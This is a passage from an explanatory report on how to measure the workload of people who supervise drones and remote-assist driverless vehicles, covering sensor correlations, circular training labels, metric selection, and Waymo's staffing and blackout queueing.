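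Planke and colleagues call the backlog score a secondary task index because it covers the lower-priority maintenance jobs, but it does not include reaction times. Gaze entropy is zero if the operator always looks at the drones in the same order, and 2 bits (log₂ 4) if the next look is equally likely to go to any of four other drones.

The ratings rose from 2.9 to 5.9 to 7.8 over the three phases. The backlog and brain index also rose significantly from each phase to the next. Clicks and gaze entropy rose after the first phase but did not differ significantly between the second and third. The average correlations over time within each person were:

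| | Brain index | Gaze entropy | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Brain index | | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gaze entropy | | | 0.65 |

A combination of the brain index and gaze entropy correlated at 0.73 with the backlog, which Planke and colleagues take as support for combining several sensors. But the correlation between the brain index and the backlog varied widely among the five students, from 0.35 to 0.88.

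The results for clicks may have been weak because students tended to direct each drone individually at first, then manage the drones in teams once there were more of them. One command to a team could replace several commands to single drones, so the number of clicks could stay the same while the operator had more to keep track of. A count of control inputs would be misleading in any job where people change their methods when they get busy.

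The stronger correlations may partly reflect the design, because all five students did the phases in the same order and the number of drones rose throughout. A new drone with no team and no active sensor could immediately add two points to the backlog, however capable the operator was. Gaze entropy can also rise because there are more places to look. Its maximum is 1 bit with three drones, since the gaze can move from one drone to only two others, and about 2.6 bits with seven.

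The brain index may also have drifted with time. On a standardised scale, it averaged −1.01 while the students rested before the mission and 0.15 while they rested afterwards, which is close to the 0.20 recorded in the second phase. Planke and colleagues suggest that this was because they did not enforce the second rest strictly enough. But if the index simply rises over an hour, it will correlate with anything else that rises. A second mission that started with many drones and ended with few would show whether the measures follow workload or time.

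### When a task model supplies the right answers

Some researchers train software to estimate workload from physiological signals. Each training example needs a label giving the operator's workload, which nobody can observe directly. The choice of labels therefore determines what the software learns.

For *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2025) collected data from 64 people who supervised a simulated aircraft. Participants tracked a target, watched gauges, managed fuel and answered radio calls, walking between two stations. As in the experiment by Heard and colleagues, the session had seven periods of light, normal or heavy taskload, in one of three orders. Sensors recorded heart rate, eye movements, speech, muscle activity and posture.

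The labels came from IMPRINT Pro, software that estimates the workload of a planned set of tasks. Giolando and Adams modelled the tasks in it before the experiment and used its values as "pseudo ground truth". Their models first estimated current workload from the sensors and then predicted workload one, two or four minutes ahead. They judged the predictions by how well they correlated with IMPRINT Pro's values.

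This is circular if the aim is to measure a particular person's workload, because the labels come from the planned tasks and two people with the same schedule get the same labels. Suppose that in a heavy period one operator is coping easily and another is overwhelmed. Software that correctly detected the difference from their heart rates and eye movements would score worse than software that had only learned the schedule.

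The results may partly reflect such a timetable. When the models used all the workload components to predict overall workload four minutes ahead, the correlation was 0.33 with two minutes of past data and 0.62 with four minutes. Giolando and Adams attribute this to a pattern that repeats about every four minutes. A repeating schedule could help a model predict the labels without providing any information about the operator.

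The models forecast overall workload one minute ahead better than repeating the latest estimate would have, with a best correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.54. Such forecasts could be useful in a system that has no data on the tasks its operator has to do. But most supervisory systems already log requests and could calculate taskload directly from the log.

The workload estimates that Heard and colleagues used have a related problem. They depended partly on IMPRINT Pro's model of the tasks a person was doing, so when the system took over some of those tasks, estimated workload would tend to fall even if the person found it tiring to keep track of what the system was doing.

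Researchers could avoid this circularity by comparing operators who have the same schedule. If the software's estimates predict which of them will respond slowly to a DRT signal, give a high workload rating or miss a failure, the estimates contain information about the operators beyond their schedule. Each of these measures has flaws, but they can all differ between two people with identical tasks.

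### What different disagreements may mean

Disagreement between measures can help a researcher identify what an operator was doing, if the researcher also collects the right additional evidence. The table lists common patterns of disagreement and, for each, an observation that could distinguish between the main explanations.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Observation that would separate them |
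|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, slow reactions | Silent problem-solving, distraction or drowsiness | Gaze and eyelids before the signal, and whether a decision follows |
| High utilisation, fast reactions | Easy routine work, or an operator who puts the signals first | Whether drones wait longer when the signals are switched on |
| High utilisation, low rating | Easy required work, or optional work that the operator can drop | How much of the work stops when an urgent request arrives |
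| Low utilisation, high rating | Demanding watching, or a short peak that dominates memory | Whether ratings during the shift are steadily high or rise only once |
| Higher rating, unchanged reactions | Load on a resource that the signal does not use, or a response too simple to be affected | Reactions to a signal for the loaded sense, and to a question that takes thought |
| Slower replies to messages, unchanged rating | Messages left until last, or fading attention that the operator has not noticed | Reaction times when no other request is waiting |
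| Better performance, higher rating | More effort, or a more demanding display | Whether the difference in ratings remains when operators aim for the same score with both displays |

The first pattern is the most worrying for supervisors because its explanations call for opposite responses. For example, a drone operator who has not clicked on anything for two minutes and takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a buzz may be working out how to bring back a damaged drone or may be falling asleep. Another alert could do harm in the first case but prevent an accident in the second.

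An eye tracker would identify some cases easily. Long eyelid closures suggest drowsiness, and an operator looking at a phone is distracted. But an operator staring at the map could be solving a problem or daydreaming. To find out which, the researcher could check whether the operator soon changes a route in a way that deals with the problem, or pause the simulation and ask what they were thinking about. Slow reactions that cluster just before such route changes point to problem-solving. If slow reactions instead become more common as a quiet shift goes on, regardless of what the drones are doing, they point to drowsiness or fading attention.

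High utilisation with fast reactions is often more reassuring, but operators can show the same pattern while putting off urgent work. An operator who approves a series of simple route changes may be busy for 80 per cent of the time and still notice every buzz. The missile supervisors who answered chat before urgent retargeting problems would also have looked busy and responsive.

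## Choosing a measure for tests and for real operations

Each extra measure can help to explain the others, but it takes time and money and may disturb the work. Researchers planning a test have to decide which measures are useful enough to justify this. A company that supervises real vehicles has fewer options and may have to do without the measure it would choose in a simulator.

### What practitioners chose

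In *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010), Donmez and Cummings asked 31 human factors practitioners to choose workload measures for a hypothetical experiment on how different sound alerts affect people who supervise several drones. The options were performance on an embedded secondary task, the NASA-TLX, and pupil size recorded with an eye tracker.

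Of the 15 participants who could choose only one measure, 10 initially chose the secondary task. Of the other 16, who could choose one, two or all three measures, 9 preferred the secondary task together with the NASA-TLX and 3 wanted the NASA-TLX alone. Familiarity doesn't explain the preference for the secondary task, because participants reported equal experience with it and the NASA-TLX, on average, though they knew pupil measurement less well.

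These choices reflect what a small group of people thought was worth collecting for one hypothetical experiment. Nobody ran the experiment or checked the choices against real operators, so they don't show which measure is most accurate. Given 10 out of 15, the share among similar practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. The participants' experience of running experiments ranged from one month to forty years. Busy time (utilisation) was not on the list, so the survey provides no evidence that practitioners prefer secondary tasks to it.

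Donmez and Cummings expected more participants to ask for all three measures. They suggest that the instructions may have discouraged this by stressing limited resources.

After their first choice, participants scored the options with two decision tools. Both tools multiplied how well a measure met each criterion by that criterion's importance, then added the benefits and subtracted the drawbacks. Among participants who could choose only one measure, one tool's recommendation matched the first choice in 73 per cent of cases and the other's in 87 per cent. This agreement is hardly independent confirmation, because the participants supplied both the scores and the importance weights. Donmez and Cummings conclude that the main value of such tools may be to remind researchers of the criteria.

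Each additional measure raises the risk of a false positive, a significant result that arises by chance. If two displays cause the same workload and a researcher tests one measure at the usual 5 per cent level, that risk is 5 per cent. With three independent measures, the risk of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Six of the 16 participants who could choose several measures misjudged this criterion, and five of them indicated that the risk goes up when there are fewer measures. A researcher can avoid the problem by naming one main measure before the test and using the others only to interpret its result.

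### Ratings alongside a secondary task

The most popular combination in the survey was self-ratings with a secondary task. Donmez and Cummings had themselves advised against it two years earlier, in the table of workload techniques in the MIT guide they wrote with Pina. They didn't explain why, and elsewhere in the guide they recommended combining ratings with other kinds of measures.

A plausible reason is that operators who have just done two tasks rate both of them together. Suppose operators rate the workload of supervising drones at 50 with an old display and 40 with a new one. When they also have to respond to a buzzer, the ratings might be 60 and 55. The gap halves, even though the new display helps as much as before, because operators with the new display use some of their freed capacity to answer the buzzer.

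The simplest remedy is to take the two measures in separate sessions. Each operator uses each display once with the buzzer and once without it, in an order that varies between operators. The researcher takes reaction times from the sessions with the buzzer and ratings from those without. Comparing the two kinds of session also shows how much the buzzer disturbs the work. However, this design needs twice as many sessions, and the researcher can no longer tell whether operators felt overloaded at the times when they reacted slowly.

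With an embedded task, the problem may not arise. If answering chat is part of the job, a rating of the whole job should include it. But the number of messages has to be realistic. If the researcher sends three times as many as operators normally get, the operators will be rating a busier job than their real one. Asking them to rate only the drone work would be simpler, but they would have to separate two loads they felt at the same time. Pina and colleagues doubt that people can reliably separate even mental from physical workload.

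The guide also describes an experiment that used both measures. It was probably the model for the survey's hypothetical experiment, since both tested sound alerts for drone supervisors. Participants supervised one or four simulated drones while listening to air traffic radio, and clicked a button whenever they heard the word "Push". Neither the number of missed calls nor the NASA-TLX scores differed significantly between conditions. Pina and colleagues concluded that the second workload measure had added nothing.

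That conclusion is too strong. The experimenters had designed the scenarios with one and four drones to be about equally demanding, so there may have been little difference to find. Two measures that both show no difference here could still disagree when workload changes, as workload measures often do in other experiments. The secondary task was also a risky choice because participants had to listen for both alerts and radio calls, and could have missed a call because an alert drowned it out. A written message would have avoided that, although reading it would have taken visual attention away from the map.

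### From the simulator to live operations

Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* (2008), recommend running controlled experiments early in development and observing the working system later. A simulator lets researchers create dangerous situations without exposing anyone to danger, but the setting is artificial. In live operations, they can study only the events that occur.

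Busy time is the easiest measure to collect in real operations, because the software usually records when each request arrives and when an operator opens and finishes it. The result still depends on what the company counts as busy. Pina and colleagues call utilisation a measure of temporal load and "not a workload measure per se", because many things besides workload affect how long people interact with a system. They still consider it useful for spotting possible overloads and for dividing work among a team, especially early in design, when designers can estimate it by simulation.

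Added signals are harder to justify on safety grounds. Researchers have used the detection response task (DRT) on real highways, but in short research drives. A company that used a buzzer on every shift would distract operators from real vehicles, and would have to show that the results justified the distraction. It could instead run the DRT in training simulators, or in occasional live sessions with a second operator ready to take over.

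Timing supervisors' answers to real requests adds no work for them, but the requests differ in difficulty, and the mix can change. Motional, a robotaxi company, told a US senator in a letter that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, the share had fallen to about 6 per cent because the vehicles had become better at avoiding obstacles by themselves.

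Motional evaluates its operators' performance using the time taken to connect and to resolve a request. To use such times as a sign of workload, a company would have to compare requests of the same kind, because the average also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose operators need 10 seconds for an obstacle and 40 seconds for anything else. If obstacles fall from 90 per cent of requests to 6 per cent, the average rises from 13 seconds to about 38, even though operators handle each kind of request as quickly as before.

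A company could also put an occasional artificial request with a known answer into the queue. One 20-second request an hour would take up 0.6 per cent of an operator's time and would produce about 160 comparable reaction times in a month of 20 eight-hour shifts. But operators who learned to recognise these requests might stop taking them seriously, and even a short one could delay help for a real vehicle.

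Ratings are easy to collect at the end of a shift, but employees may adjust them if staffing depends on the results. Long shifts of eight or twelve hours also make it harder for employees to recall their workload accurately.

The hardest problem in choosing a measure is that emergencies are rare. The best test of a measure of spare capacity would be whether it predicts how well operators cope when something goes badly wrong, but Donmez and colleagues point out that operators in most fields can go through an entire career without a critical event.

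Suppose operators mishandle 10 per cent of engine failures when a measure shows plenty of spare capacity, and 30 per cent when it shows little. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this large and useful difference, a researcher would need about 60 failures at each level of capacity, or 120 in all. If each operator has one engine failure every five years, a centre with 50 operators would need about 12 years to collect them. It would take longer if operators were rarely short of capacity, because few of the failures would then happen at those times.

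A researcher can stage many failures in a simulator, but only the first one really surprises a participant. A test of how people cope with the unexpected would therefore need about 120 people, many more than took part in most of the drone experiments described so far. An easier option is to test the measure against more common trouble, such as a vehicle stopped in an awkward place. However, a measure that predicts how well people handle common trouble might not predict how well they handle an emergency.

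### Drone research before large-scale operation

By 2022, studies of people who supervise several drones had produced little evidence from live operations. ASSURE, a group of US universities, reviewed about 100 papers for the Federal Aviation Administration in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). Federal rules then prohibited one person from operating several drones at once, and the agency wanted to know what it would take to change them.

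Most of the studies tested people in simulations, and most of the simulations didn't model the aircraft's movements realistically. None was a field study with aircraft flying the kinds of missions companies were planning. Participants generally had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other aviation experience. The number of vehicles ranged from two to twenty, whereas ASSURE's own model of a delivery operation had one supervisor for up to 100 drones. The 100 was a modelling assumption, so it isn't evidence that one person can supervise that many.

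Most studies measured workload with ratings, usually the NASA-TLX. ASSURE considers this over-reliance a serious obstacle to finding out what supervisors need. Some studies used physiological or behavioural measures, but very few recorded safety outcomes such as collisions, lost drones or violations of airspace rules. For a regulator, the lack of safety data is probably a more serious problem than the over-reliance on ratings, because even a perfectly accurate workload rating can't be turned into a limit on the number of drones unless someone has found out at what rating supervisors start to lose drones.

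### How many driverless vehicles for each remote assistant?

Remote assistance for driverless vehicles has gone much further in real operation. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about it, including a request for any internal policies on the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no ratio in its reply.

The robotaxi company Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per assistant must have been lower whenever part of the fleet was out of service.

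Assistants don't have vehicles of their own to look after, so this ratio is not a fan-out. When a vehicle needs advice on how to proceed, it sends a request to an available assistant with the right certification, who responds and then returns to a common pool. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says it tracks how often vehicles request help by city and time of day, and combines this with forecasts of trips and mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Staffing is therefore based on expected taskload. The request rate and the time each request takes would together give expected utilisation, but they don't measure how demanding the assistants find the work.

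The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant is very little help in working out how busy assistants are. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week, so there are at most 106 seconds of an assistant's time for each ride. If every ride led to one 20-second request, assistants would be busy for 19 per cent of the time. With three such requests per ride, the figure would be 57 per cent. Both are compatible with the same ratio. Outsiders can't work out which is closer to the truth, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote operators step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

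Waymo could easily calculate utilisation for its assistants, and the measure suits their job better than it suits drone supervision. Waymo stresses that its assistants do not watch vehicles between requests, so they are free when no request is open, whereas a drone supervisor still has to watch the screen for trouble between tasks. Assistants could still become less alert during a quiet hour.

Reaction times are harder to interpret because, according to Waymo, its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. Leaving these requests out of the average distorts it, as leaving out misses does in the DRT, because a vehicle has more time to resolve a request itself when the assistants are slow. The company would also need to record any time an assistant spent reading a request before the vehicle withdrew it.

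Response times also don't measure whether the advice was right. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. There is no indication that the assistant was overloaded, but a log of response times alone would not have shown the mistake.

Regulators set some limits on how many vehicles each person may supervise. Human Progress (2026), a website and not a legal source, reports that China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles and has since loosened the rule. It attributes the requirement to concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and mentions no workload measure. The gap between 3 and 43 vehicles per person may largely reflect the rules, how often the vehicles request help, and whether someone has to watch them between requests,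 so it can't be read as a difference in how many vehicles a person can handle.

### Shared queues and sudden demand

Waiting times are also a weaker guide to workload when operators share a queue. Suppose ten operators each look after their own vehicles, handle 20-second requests and are busy for 80 per cent of the time. The queueing formula for a single operator gives an average wait of 80 seconds. If the ten share one queue, they are just as busy, but the formula for several operators gives an average wait of about 4 seconds, because a request waits only when all ten are busy.

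Each operator is just as busy as before, so the short wait does not mean that anyone has more spare capacity. The reserve for an unexpected problem now consists mostly of colleagues who happen to be free, on average two of the ten. At Waymo, the reserve for difficult cases is smaller than you would expect from the total of 70, because only some assistants are certified to handle them.

Sharing helps when vehicles get into difficulty at different times, but much less when they all do so at once. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, requests from Waymo's vehicles rose so sharply that they overwhelmed its remote assistance. Groups of robotaxis stood motionless at intersections.

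If 1,000 vehicles asked for help at the same moment and all 70 assistants could respond, the assistants would clear the queue in about five minutes at 20 seconds per request. If the requests were harder and took two minutes each, clearing the queue would take almost half an hour. Even with every assistant fully occupied, that would hardly change monthly utilisation, because half an hour is less than 0.1 per cent of a month. A company that wants to know whether it has enough staff for a blackout therefore has to simulate one, with realistic requests and the number of assistants who would be on duty.
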